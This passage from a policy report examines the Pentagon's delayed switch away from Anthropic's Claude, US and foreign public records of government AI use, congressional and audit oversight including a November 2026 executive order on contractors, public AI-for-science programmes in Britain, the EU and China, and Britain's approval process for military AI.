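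The department missed the deadline. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He didn't say whether he meant systems, users or work. If 90 small tools had moved and ten large ones hadn't, most of the work might still have depended on Claude.

On October 5, the department told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". People familiar with the matter said that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to the BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The department therefore stopped about five weeks late, and the BBC could not establish why.

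The date when Maven stopped using Claude is also unclear. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in Maven but gave no date for its removal. Kahn thought the delay showed that such models "are not just plug and play". According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), when an interviewer asked in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael answered only that it wasn't doing so for "war activities", supply chain work or the uses that Anthropic refuses. His answer doesn't rule out other uses, though he may just have been speaking loosely.

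Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. An IT contractor told StratNews Global that Claude was the best. Neither claim comes with test results, and Michael was defending his own decision. Comparing a new version of one model with an old version of another is also weak evidence of which supplier is better.

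### What a tested exit plan needs

An agency may have to leave a supplier because of a dispute, a bankruptcy, a security flaw or a better product. A plan for leaving should include:

- **A list of every place where the model runs**, including inside other companies' software.
- **A second model with its own approval** on the same network and for the same data.
- **A set of real tasks with known answers**, which staff run on both models after each update.
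- **Copies of prompts, data and connecting software** in formats that the portability clauses in the contract guarantee.
- **A way to work without any model**, which staff practise often enough to remember.
- **An order of removal**, with one official who decides which work moves first and when a replacement is good enough.
- **A final check** for forgotten accounts, connections and payments, so that "ceased" has a definite meaning.

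A command could test its plan for replacing a model by switching off its main model for two days during an exercise and recording how long the change takes, which tasks fail and how many errors the second model makes. If it had, for example, 200 connections to the old model and each needed new testing, it would have to move almost eight a week to meet a 180-day deadline. If it managed only three a week in the exercise, it would need more people, fewer connections or about 15 months to finish.

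Keeping a second model ready costs money, and the agency has to repeat its tests whenever either model changes. If a chatbot that drafts travel memos becomes unavailable, staff can write the memos by hand for a week, which may be cheaper than keeping a backup. An agency that uses a model for intelligence work during a war would do better to pay for the backup.

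## Publishing records and checking deployments from outside

Civilian agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to, so outsiders learn about military AI mostly from auditors, court cases, reporters and Congress. In November 2026 President Trump ordered government contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their federal work, which could make Congress a weaker source.

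### Seven kinds of public record

| Record | What a reader can learn | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Use-case inventory | Purpose, supplier, stage and risk class of each civilian use | Error rates, cost, model version |
| Compliance plan | How an agency sorts and checks its uses | Results for any particular system |
| Waiver summary | Which safeguard an agency has dropped, and why | Details of uses that the agency keeps secret |
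| Contract notice | Buyer, supplier and value | How staff use the product, and often which model is inside |
| Budget papers | What an agency plans to spend on a programme | Classified programmes, and AI inside larger budget lines |
| Test report | Whether a system worked, and in what conditions | Many military results, now behind a login |
| System card | The developer's own tests of a model | How the model performs inside an agency's system |

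Compliance plans show how much an agency relies on its staff to report their own AI uses. Under the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), each office reports its AI uses once a year and identifies the high-impact ones. If the owner of a high-impact use can't put the safeguards in place, the chief AI officer decides whether to waive them or end the use. A use that its office doesn't recognise as risky might never reach that officer, though the department's technology staff also plan to ask for a risk checklist when they review AI purchases. The governance board that oversees this process has to meet only once a year.

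Waiver summaries are one of the few things the Defense Department must publish about its AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the department from the inventory but required it to post a summary of each waiver by April 3, 2026. M-25-21's safeguards don't apply to national security systems, so the summaries would cover only the department's more ordinary software. When an agency withholds a use from the public, it must still publish how many safeguards it has waived for it.

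### The 2025 inventory

The latest federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Of these, 445 are high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Government Executive calculates that the total rose by 105 per cent in a year, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a rise of nearly 70 per cent. They used different totals for 2024, because OMB's first count of about 1,700 uses later grew to 2,133.

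Part of the increase comes from better reporting. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, and the agency told FedScoop that it had mainly added research uses it previously left out. The Energy Department listed 340 uses, up from 79 the year before. The *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists only three of those 79 as affecting rights or safety, the categories that came before "high-impact". By 2025 the department ranked fourth for high-impact uses.

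The totals don't measure how much staff use AI, because one entry might be a laboratory robot and another a chatbot for 10,000 people. OMB also lets agencies report 20 everyday uses collectively, including drafting documents, writing code and searching agency records. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* has a separate spreadsheet for these uses, with estimated numbers of licences.

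Several exemptions matter for science and defence:

- The Defense Department and intelligence agencies don't submit an inventory.
- Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system.
- Agencies also leave out basic and applied research, unless it is meant to produce an AI tool for the agency, the AI significantly influences decisions about individuals, or the agency has agreed to put the result into operation.
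- Agencies may withhold information that the law protects from release, but they must publish the rest of the entry. They may not withhold anything to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency.

The Energy Department's inventory therefore won't include a model that helps design warheads on a classified network, and it probably won't include an agent that proposes alloys for basic research. Contractor-run laboratories also fall outside the legal definition of an agency. The GAO selected 12 agencies, including the Defense Department, for a review of generative AI, but it could examine the inventories of only 11 because of the defence exemption.

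Following a use from one year to the next can also be hard. FedScoop noticed that the FBI's use of Amazon's Rekognition software appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the 2024 one. Agencies must now list a retired use for one more year, and about 9 per cent of the 2025 entries are retired uses. But not every agency maintains the required identification numbers, and OMB lets agencies delete them from the public version. If an agency also renames a project, a reader may not be able to tell whether it is old or new.

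The risk labels are also open to dispute. Agencies decided that 110 uses on the presumed high-impact list weren't high-impact, often because the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this test is extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question is easier to answer, but it would also cover a search tool that an official consults briefly, so agencies would have far more uses to review.

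Several agencies edited their inventories around the April deadline for safeguards, and some removed the high-impact label from some AI uses. These removals could be corrections or a way to avoid the safeguards. A public note giving the old label, the new label and the reason would help readers tell which.

### An Energy Department entry beside Maven

One Energy Department entry describes an AI tool from Dataminr that gives staff information about incidents around nuclear weapons sites and other department locations. FedScoop reported on the entry in *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI*. The Maven Smart System, the military's targeting software, is a useful comparison because the public knows more about it than about most military AI.

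| Question | Dataminr tool | Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Speeds up reports of incidents near sites | Finds and ranks targets, according to researchers and press reports |
| Supplier | Dataminr | Palantir for the platform; officials and reporters have named some of the models |
| Risk class | A required field, but FedScoop doesn't give the answer | None published |
| Test evidence | No information on reducing risk | No separate entry in the test office's latest department-wide or Army chapters |
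| Date | In use since January 2025 | Began in 2017; date of the switch from Claude unclear |
| Responsible office | A required field; questions go to a central address | No inventory entry to name one |
| Main missing facts | Missed incidents, false alarms, cost | Wrong targets, current models, terms of approval |

The lack of test evidence for the Dataminr tool may be within the rules. OMB asks about testing, independent review and fail-safes only for deployed uses that are high-impact. Whether the tool qualifies depends on what staff do with an alert. If a site director would evacuate a building because of the alert alone, the tool is a principal basis for a decision about safety. If a duty officer first checks with local police, the department could argue that the tool is not a principal basis.

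Readers couldn't learn how well the tool works even from a complete high-impact entry, because the question about testing is multiple choice. An agency can answer that it has tested a system without publishing the error rate. The department could judge this tool against the incidents its guards recorded last year, by measuring how many the tool reported, how early it reported them, and how many false alarms it raised.

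The department's claim about savings is also ambiguous. It says the AI replaces "a large team that would be required for coding and development". FedScoop's headline suggests that AI took over work from emergency staff, but Stephen Weymouth, a professor at Georgetown University, reads the entry as a comparison with the staff needed to build a similar system in-house. On his reading, the saving is the difference in cost between buying a system and building one, and the department may never have employed the team. To support the claim, the entry would need to give the contract price and an estimated cost of building the system in-house.

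Federal spending records may not show the price of a particular use, because they list contracts, and one Dataminr contract might cover several uses. The 2024 inventory linked uses to specific contracts and solicitations, according to *AI in Action*, but OMB's list of fields for 2025 has no such link. Restoring the link would be an easy improvement.

Nearly everything in the Maven column comes from researchers' interviews with soldiers, a reporter's book and officials' remarks to journalists, rather than from the official AI record. These sources can describe a system well, but nobody has to update them when the Army changes a model. The public also has no official figure for how much bad weather affects Maven's algorithms.

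### Who can demand more

| Outside check | What it can compel | Access to classified material |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Members and cleared staff of the relevant committees |
| Appropriations | Reports, by holding back money until an agency delivers them | Yes, including classified annexes to spending bills |
| Government Accountability Office | Agency records, through a court if necessary | Cleared auditors, with tighter limits on intelligence |
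| Inspectors general | Agency records, and contractors' documents by subpoena | Yes, but the defence secretary can stop some audits and must give Congress the reasons |
| Courts | Evidence, and an end to unlawful actions, once somebody sues | Judges can read it in private |
| Press | Nothing directly; reporters can request records and sue for them | No right to it |

Much of what the public knows about how the government manages AI comes from the GAO, including which tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan are unfinished. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, the GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 of them to correct or complete their inventories. GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) reports experts' warnings that AI can expose personal information in raw data. The GAO can't force an agency to follow its advice,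 but congressional committees can ask the agency why it hasn't.

The GAO's independence may now be in doubt. In November Trump nominated Eric Ueland to lead it for a 15-year term. Ueland is the deputy director for management at OMB, the office that writes the inventory rules, so he would audit policies he helped to run. He has promised to oversee the administration. Senators could ask him to stay out of audits of OMB's AI guidance, which the GAO criticised in March.

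Appropriations committees have the most direct power over agencies because they can refuse money, as both chambers did for the Energy Department's proposed AI and quantum office. They could also attach a condition, such as withholding a tenth of a programme's money until the agency reports its error rates. That condition works only if somebody reads the report and the committee is willing to delay a programme it supports.

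Courts can reveal facts that the government would never publish, but only about the dispute before them. Judge Lin's order in the Anthropic case, for example, quoted officials' emails and showed that the Pentagon's risk memo came after the ban. Someone also has to sue first, which would be much harder for a civilian abroad harmed by a targeting error than for a company with a cancelled contract.

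The BBC cited unnamed sources when it reported that Pentagon staff were still using Claude weeks after the deadline. An inspector general could check such a claim more reliably by reviewing each office's account logs. But the president can dismiss an inspector general, and a report on classified networks might never become public.

Congressional committees can question a company directly, which matters when the agency doesn't understand a model well. In November, for example, executives of the software company Oracle testified before the House and Senate Veterans' Affairs committees. FedScoop mentions the hearings in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, its report on Trump's new rules for such requests.

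### The November 2026 order on contractors

In the White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026), signed on November 20 as Executive Order 14438, Trump gave contractors and subcontractors two main duties. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) quotes the text:

- **Notify.** Contractors must immediately tell the White House and the contracting agency of any "pending or future congressional request" about their "communications or work with the executive branch".
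- **Withhold.** They must "abide by any instructions" to hold back communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal deliberations confidential.

Agencies must also coordinate with the White House and contractors on "appropriate responses" to Congress. If a contractor doesn't comply, the agency must consider ending its contracts or barring it from new ones, but neither penalty is automatic (Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*). OMB must write guidance but has no deadline.

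Trump argues that officials need to discuss sensitive matters frankly with contractors. If those discussions could reach Congress without the government's knowledge, he says, officials would share less and important programmes would suffer. He also accuses congressional leaders of "harassing" private companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that presidents of both parties have used executive privilege against Congress, though the protection is far from absolute. The timing suggests another motive, since Democrats won both chambers on November 3, take control in January, and have made government contracts a main target for investigation.

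Representative Robert Garcia, who is expected to lead the House Oversight Committee, called the order a "blatant attack" on Congress's right to conduct oversight. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order was "clearly unconstitutional". Her article *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority* (2026) describes companies as having to choose between an immediate existential risk to their business and contempt proceedings later. Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) finds no express protection from contempt of Congress for a contractor that follows White House instructions.

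The order also leaves basic terms undefined. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* warns that a "request" might include an informal question from a single member of Congress, and says the order has no detailed procedure for deciding what is privileged. *A Highwire Act*, from the same publication, says lawsuits are possible over contractors' freedom of speech, Congress's power to enforce subpoenas, and the procurement law that Trump relied on.

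The duty to report a request is broader than the duty to withhold material. Suppose a committee asks a developer for the results of its own tests of a model that the Pentagon uses. The developer must report the request because it concerns work for the government. But the duty to withhold covers only privileged communications, and a test that the company ran for all its customers isn't obviously a communication with the government. The developer would therefore have a good argument for handing over the results. Its emails with Pentagon officials about those results are much more likely to be withheld.

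Under the new order, Congress could lose access to records like Emil Michael's "very close" email to Anthropic, which Lin used as evidence against the government. If a committee had asked Anthropic for that email under the order, the White House could have called it privileged and told the company not to provide it. A court might well reject the claim that privilege covers a message to the other side in a negotiation, but a ruling could take months.

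The order could also affect public science. The University of California and Battelle run national laboratories under federal contracts, so if a committee asked one of them about an accident with an AI-controlled robot, the duty to notify would probably apply. It is less clear whether the order covers a company that has only an other transaction agreement, which isn't an ordinary procurement contract, because the order has no definitions that resolve this.

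Employees can still go to Congress themselves. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* explains that existing laws protect contractors' staff who tell members of Congress about certain kinds of misconduct or danger. An engineer who reasonably believes that a targeting model poses a substantial and specific danger to public safety could be protected. These laws don't apply to the intelligence agencies, and Tillipman notes that they don't protect a company from losing its contracts for answering a committee.

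### Releasing part of the record

There are good reasons for some secrecy. An enemy who learned that a targeting model fails in fog would attack in fog. A spy with a list of the databases connected to an intelligence system would know where to look. Publishing every prompt would expose personal data and companies' trade secrets. Documents that are harmless individually can also reveal a weakness when read together, and the Pentagon was concerned about this when it put the test office's reports behind a login.

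The harms of secrecy are less visible. If one military command keeps a model's failure secret, another may buy the same model and repeat the failure. Congress may pay for a system without knowing that its users distrust it. People harmed by an error can't challenge a decision if they don't know that software contributed to it. Secrecy also makes it easier to hide incompetence, and outsiders can't tell whether a weakness is being withheld for security or to avoid embarrassment.

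A government can publish the main document and put the sensitive parts in a classified annex for people with clearance. The law on waivers for autonomous weapons already allows this. The notice to Congress could give the type of weapon and the end date, and the annex could give the place and the sensor. But officials decide what goes in the annex, and members of Congress who read it can't tell voters about it. A GAO auditor with clearance could read both parts each year and state publicly whether the open part gives a fair picture.

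Delayed release suits information that becomes less useful to an enemy over time. The Defense Department already withholds its contract data from the public spending database for 90 days. It could publish test results once it has fixed a fault or retired a model. Claude would be a good first case, since the department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products. Testers would have to remove anything that reveals how they examine the replacement models. A fixed publication date would be safer than a promise to publish "when appropriate".

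Aggregate counts can show a trend without describing any single event. Suppose the department reported 14 serious errors in 20,000 recommendations from its targeting software one year, and 28 in 50,000 the next. The number of errors doubled, but the rate fell from 7 to 5.6 per 10,000 recommendations. Publishing only the number of errors would make the software seem to have got worse, and publishing only the rate would hide how many people might be at risk. The incident repository in the Senate's draft defence bill could supply the figures.

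Such counts still depend on people reporting their mistakes. A command that encourages reporting could look worse than one that punishes it, so the department should list near misses separately and state how many units reported nothing. If only one unit uses a system, publishing its count could reveal what happened there, so the department could first combine counts from several units. An inspector general could compare a random sample of missions with the reports to estimate how many errors the counts missed.

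## Public science programmes outside the United States

The US Genesis Mission aims to bring models, data and computing together on one platform, while programmes elsewhere are less integrated. Britain mostly gives researchers time on public supercomputers. The European Union coordinates funding, along with computers that its member states partly own. China's "AI Plus" policy directs ministries and provinces to bring AI into many fields, starting with science.

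UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is Britain's main public research funder. RAISE is the EU's new virtual institute for AI in science, and EuroHPC is the body through which the EU and European countries jointly own supercomputers. Computing time is measured in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour.

| | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Lead in AI-driven science; trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030 | Become a hub for AI-driven science | Spread AI-based research methods |
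| Money | Up to £137 million for the strategy | €107 million for the RAISE pilot | No sum in the policy |
| Computing allocation | Up to 1.4 million GPU hours per project | Varies by EuroHPC call | No figure in the policy |
| Responsible body | UKRI and the business and science department | European Commission; EuroHPC for machines | National Development and Reform Commission coordinates |
| Access rules | Work in Britain that aims to benefit it | Set by each call | Not in the policy |
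| Published records | Calls and rules; some awards; records of some government tools | Calls, grants and awarded projects | Policies and ethics rules |
| Dangerous biology or chemistry | Ethics criterion; AI framework promised | Applicants declare misuse risks | Ethics committee; second review for listed research |

### How Britain shares out its supercomputers

The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) concentrates on engineering biology, fusion energy, materials, medical research and quantum technologies, partly because Britain is already strong in them. Ministers give creating new datasets priority over cleaning up old ones. They want to follow the example of the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists spent fifty years filling. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

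The UK's published funding figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. The strategy treats its £137 million as part of £2 billion for the government's wider AI plan between 2026 and 2030. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer in Parliament, Lloyd (2026) gives a figure of up to £2 billion for public computing alone. The UK government also reports that UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years.

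Researchers get computing time, not cash, from the AI Research Resource. It consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes, and the strategy promises a fourth:

- **Gateway** gives up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, the equivalent of fewer than five chips running day and night. It suits first-time users and tests of new code.
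- **Rapid Access** gives small and medium-sized firms up to 20,000 hours over three months.
- **AI Open Access** gives projects in the priority areas between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours over six or twelve months.
- **System takeover** would give one project up to 1.4 million hours in two weeks, about 80 per cent of capacity.

Free computing is a subsidy, so companies have to pay part of their project's costs. In the Open Access call, public computing could cover up to 70 per cent of the cost of a small firm's feasibility study, but only 45 per cent for a project closer to market. A firm that received £45,000 worth of computing time for a project closer to market therefore had to cover at least £55,000 of other costs.

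The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered about 8 million GPU hours, roughly a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. This was enough for five projects of the largest size or 160 of the smallest. The government had appointed an independent panel of scientists and computing experts to review proposals for an earlier call, which closed in December 2025, but this time applicants reviewed each other's proposals. Each applicant read up to five, and anyone who missed the review deadline lost their own place in the competition. UKRI sorted the proposals into three tiers, and a partly random draw could decide between those in the middle tier. UKRI and the business and science department made the final choice, and they can pause a project if an urgent national need arises.

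A random draw is reasonable when reviewers can't tell which of two good proposals is better, and UK Research and Innovation assigns reviews so that applicants can't gain by marking down a competitor. But applicants may dislike showing their plans to rivals, and a reviewer who knows computing but not virology could miss a serious risk.

The machines have grown more slowly than promised. In February 2026 Lloyd said that £36 million would expand Dawn, then the Cambridge machine, sixfold by spring. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), another minister's answer, shows that in late April Dawn still had about 1,024 chips and Isambard-AI about 5,448, the same as in July 2025. Zenith has since taken Dawn's place on the government's list. A twentyfold expansion of the whole resource by 2030 is still only planned.

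The same public computers can also be used for defence research. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited university researchers to apply for computing time and listed defence and national security among its four priorities. So an outsider can't tell whether a project is civilian just from knowing which computer it uses.

In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the science department, which had written the strategy. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) explains that AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, while science went to the business department. A large biology project that needs both computing time and a security test now requires two departments to cooperate.

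### Agreements, purchases and transparency records in Britain

The British government signed memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. Like the first Genesis agreements, these aren't purchase contracts. The DeepMind memorandum offers the most to scientists. The company promised them priority access to some of its science models and planned to open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026.

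Departments have had official guidelines on buying AI since 2020, which advise against buying systems that nobody can inspect and against depending on one supplier. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of a letter to Parliament, reports that the science department postponed a newer procurement framework to September 2026 because of limited resources and reorganisation.

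The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is Britain's nearest equivalent to the US use-case inventory. Central departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences a decision affecting the public, or that deals with the public directly. The record covers the tool's purpose, owner, supplier, data, human oversight and risks, so it can give a fuller account of a system than a row in the US inventory. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, but departments have added more since.

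Most scientific uses fall outside the standard. A model that proposes alloys isn't used to make decisions about the public, so its users don't have to publish a record. A department that used a model to score grant applications would probably have to publish one.

Older research machines offer a better example of openness. DiRAC, a computing service for physics and astronomy, publishes the time it gives each project. ARCHER2, the national supercomputer, also publishes how much of that time each project has used, so readers can see which projects asked for more than they needed. The AI Research Resource should publish both figures for every award.

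### What the National Audit Office found

*DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026), an independent audit for Parliament by the National Audit Office, found that officials had been too slow to replace the ARCHER2 supercomputer. ARCHER2 ranked 22nd in the world when it opened in 2021 and has since fallen to 88th. Two government reviews had called for a plan to replace such systems, but ministers did not publish one until July 2025. They had cancelled a more powerful successor in 2024 because of short-term costs.

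The new machine will cost up to £750 million to build and run for five years. ARCHER2 was due to close in November 2026, at least 13 months before its replacement starts. UKRI expects a few smaller systems to partly fill the gap. The gap could also affect AI research, because much of ARCHER2's work is simulation, and scientists train some AI models on simulation data.

Delay is especially harmful in computing because a supercomputer often needs replacing after about five years. Electricity is another limit, and the replacement can start in 2027 only because the University of Edinburgh had already paid for a 30-megawatt grid connection.

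The auditors viewed the National Quantum Computing Centre more favourably, because officials sped up approvals and the Treasury agreed a ten-year budget of at least £287 million. They also found that UKRI had given its facilities no specific guidance on monitoring performance. The science department told them that the resulting inconsistency made it harder to report publicly on what the facilities achieve. In 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that UKRI lacked clearly defined objectives, which made it difficult to hold to account.

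### Europe's pooled money and machines

The Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) is a virtual institute meant to pool data, computing, talent and funding, according to the European Open Science Cloud (EOSC, 2025). It is therefore a way to coordinate existing bodies rather than a new laboratory. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) prepared for RAISE in October 2025. The pilot began a month later with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025).

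European Pharmaceutical Review reports that the Commission set aside a larger sum, €600 million, for researchers and start-ups to use AI gigafactories, very large computing centres that were still only planned. Gülen (2025), in *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science*, wrongly counts the €600 million as part of the pilot, whose budget is much smaller.

EuroHPC already offers researchers time on supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany, which in 2025 became Europe's first to reach exascale, a billion billion calculations a second. Researchers apply through competitive calls, and EuroHPC publishes the winning projects. The EU controls at most half the time on each machine it helps to buy, and the countries that paid the rest of the cost allocate their own share.

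Ownership explains much of the difference between the European and US programmes. The US energy secretary can direct laboratories that his department owns, whereas the European Commission has to persuade 27 governments and many independent universities. The Commission can offer them money, but only within a fixed budget period. Its *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* leaves the further development of RAISE to the 2028–2034 budget.

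The European Court of Auditors reported in 2024 that the Commission wasn't monitoring its AI investments well enough to know what they achieved. That audit came before the RAISE pilot, so it doesn't show whether the pilot works. The pilot should publish measures that would let auditors find out.

### When the EU's research exclusion ends

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A separate exclusion covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into use, but not tests in real-world conditions.

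Suppose a university builds a model that looks for cancer in images of cells:

1. **Its scientists use the model only to study how tumours grow.** The research exclusion applies.
2. **They develop a version for hospitals and test it on old images.** The model now has another purpose, but the exclusion for development before market applies.
3. **They try it on current patients in a working clinic.** This is a real-world test, so the development exclusion no longer covers it. Medical device law may apply too.
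4. **A hospital uses it for diagnosis, or a company sells it.** The Act applies in full, with duties that depend on the risk.

Publishing the model free of charge is harder to classify, because the Act's test is whether somebody supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a free product can be commercial. A university that wants to keep the exclusion should limit the model to research and state that limit in the licence.

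The exclusion also doesn't apply just because someone uses a system for research. If a chemist asks a commercial chatbot to plan an experiment, the chatbot's developer still has duties under the Act, because it didn't make the chatbot solely for research.

The main weakness of this approach is that it exempts systems based on their purpose, regardless of how dangerous they are. The Act can exclude a model built only to study toxins yet cover a much less hazardous tool for sorting job applications. The exclusion is meant to protect scientific freedom and avoid paperwork for thousands of harmless experiments, so other laws have to deal with the few dangerous ones.

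### What China's official texts show

China's State Council issued its opinions on "AI Plus" in August 2025, with science first among six fields. Officials are to build large scientific models, add AI to major research facilities and open up high-quality scientific data. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, coordinates the work.

The numerical targets are for adoption, with use of new AI devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A laboratory could contribute to those figures without discovering anything. Counts of GenAI.mil users also measure use rather than results.

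The rules on research ethics are more specific. Since December 2023, institutions working in life sciences, medicine or AI have had to set up an ethics committee if their research touches sensitive areas. A committee has at least seven members, including people from outside the institution. Outside experts must carry out a second review of certain projects, including those that create new species that could seriously affect people or the environment, and those that develop highly autonomous decision systems that carry risks to safety or health. An AI agent that ran a hazardous laboratory might well count as such a system. The committee normally rechecks projects that need this second review at least every six months.

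These texts are public, but they don't show how often committees reject a project, which laboratories receive computing time, or how much the state spends on AI for science. Institutions must register their listed projects on a national platform, which informs officials but not necessarily the public. A published paper and replication by other laboratories can confirm a single discovery, but they aren't evidence that the policy caused it.

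### Who would notice a dangerous project

Britain's strategy promises a framework for safely deploying "AI scientists", agents that carry out research from start to finish, and says the work will consider biological security. In the meantime, applicants to the Open Access call were scored on how they would handle ethical questions, but the call's guidance doesn't mention dangerous pathogens or toxic chemicals. British safety law controls laboratories that handle pathogens, but a project that only runs a model might never use such a laboratory.

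Applicants to Horizon Europe must declare whether others could misuse their results, and the Commission can send a proposal for closer review. This process relies on applicants to recognise the danger and report it honestly. China's second review depends less on the applicant's judgment, though its list covers biology better than chemistry.

Britain's strategy calls for better models of toxicity so that companies can drop harmful drugs early, but a model that predicts which molecules are poisonous could also help someone look for poisons. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds Britain, the EU's members and China, but it contains no test that a reviewer of computing applications could apply to such a model. UKRI could have a specialist read every biology and chemistry proposal that is awarded computing time before the team gets access. Each call makes at most 160 awards, so this would be affordable.

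### Computing time is not yet a scientific result

The British strategy gives several examples of success, which show different things. Liverpool's mobile robot chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst. This is a measured result, but the researchers published it in 2020, long before the strategy. A Cambridge team has trained MACE, a model of molecules and materials, on Isambard-AI, which shows that the machine works and can be used to produce research tools. An Oxford team received 10,000 GPU hours to work on cancer vaccines, but this award shows only what the team hopes to do.

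The University of Bristol's *Bristol Centre for Supercomputing receives National Infrastructure Excellence Award* describes a cancer programme on Isambard-AI that has support from several funders and is mentioned in the national cancer plan. These are signs of confidence from people who know the field, but they don't show that the programme has made patients better off.

The aim of producing trial-ready drugs within 100 days is better specified than the aim of doubling research productivity, because it has a measure and a date. But the strategy doesn't define when the 100 days begin. They could run from the discovery of a disease, the choice of a protein to target, or the first promising molecule, and starting from the last would make the aim much easier to achieve. The strategy also gives no figure for how long the work takes now.

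UKRI could use Britain's random draw to measure cheaply what the computing time adds. Proposals in the middle tier are of similar quality, and the draw decides which of them get time. In two years UKRI could compare the winners with the losers by counting working models, confirmed findings and failed projects. Some losers will find computing elsewhere, which would make the benefit look smaller, and one call may have too few projects to detect anything but a large difference. UKRI would need to combine several calls and start tracking the losers now.

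## Military acquisition and testing outside the United States

British defence teams must follow Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) as soon as they consider using AI. The directive, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers language models in personnel software as well as programs that look for targets. It excludes common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, when the risk from their output is low.

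### How Britain approves a military AI system

Each of the ministry's main organisations, such as the Army, appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that the right checks exist. A project then goes through roughly six steps:

1. **Find the senior officer and ask for legal advice.** Lawyers identify the relevant national and international law at the start and again at later stages.
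2. **Assess the ethical risk.** The team lists everyone the system could affect, including the targets of military action. It checks the design against five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.
3. **Rate the risk.** The team combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is.
4. **Gather evidence.** The team tests the system in the conditions it is meant for, at the edges of those conditions and beyond them. It keeps some data apart for a separate team to verify the results.
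5. **Get approval** at the level that matches the rating.
6. **Monitor the system.** After an update, the team tests old abilities as well as new ones. If the system behaves unacceptably, the team must take it out of use until the right officials have reviewed it.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
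| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which can delegate the decision |

The rating measures the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose the Army would rate a targeting assistant "severe" on its own, but "moderate" if an analyst checks each recommendation. The Army could then approve the assistant without asking the second permanent secretary. But if tired analysts accept nearly every recommendation, the risk is still severe and the decision was made at too low a level. The Army should have to show that analysts catch mistakes before it counts their checks as a safeguard.

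The directive requires teams to reach a level of confidence that fits the harm a failure could cause, but it sets no error rates. If AI replaces a person or older software, teams may argue that the risk is no greater than before, which at least gives testers a baseline. For large or risky projects, the directive recommends but does not require an ethics manager and an independent ethics check.

In Britain, staff who produce anything with AI covered by JSP 936 must state in it that they used AI. This rule would also be useful on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil.

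The directive's cover note describes many of the requirements as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that can't comply fully may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk.

### What Parliament and the ministry have found

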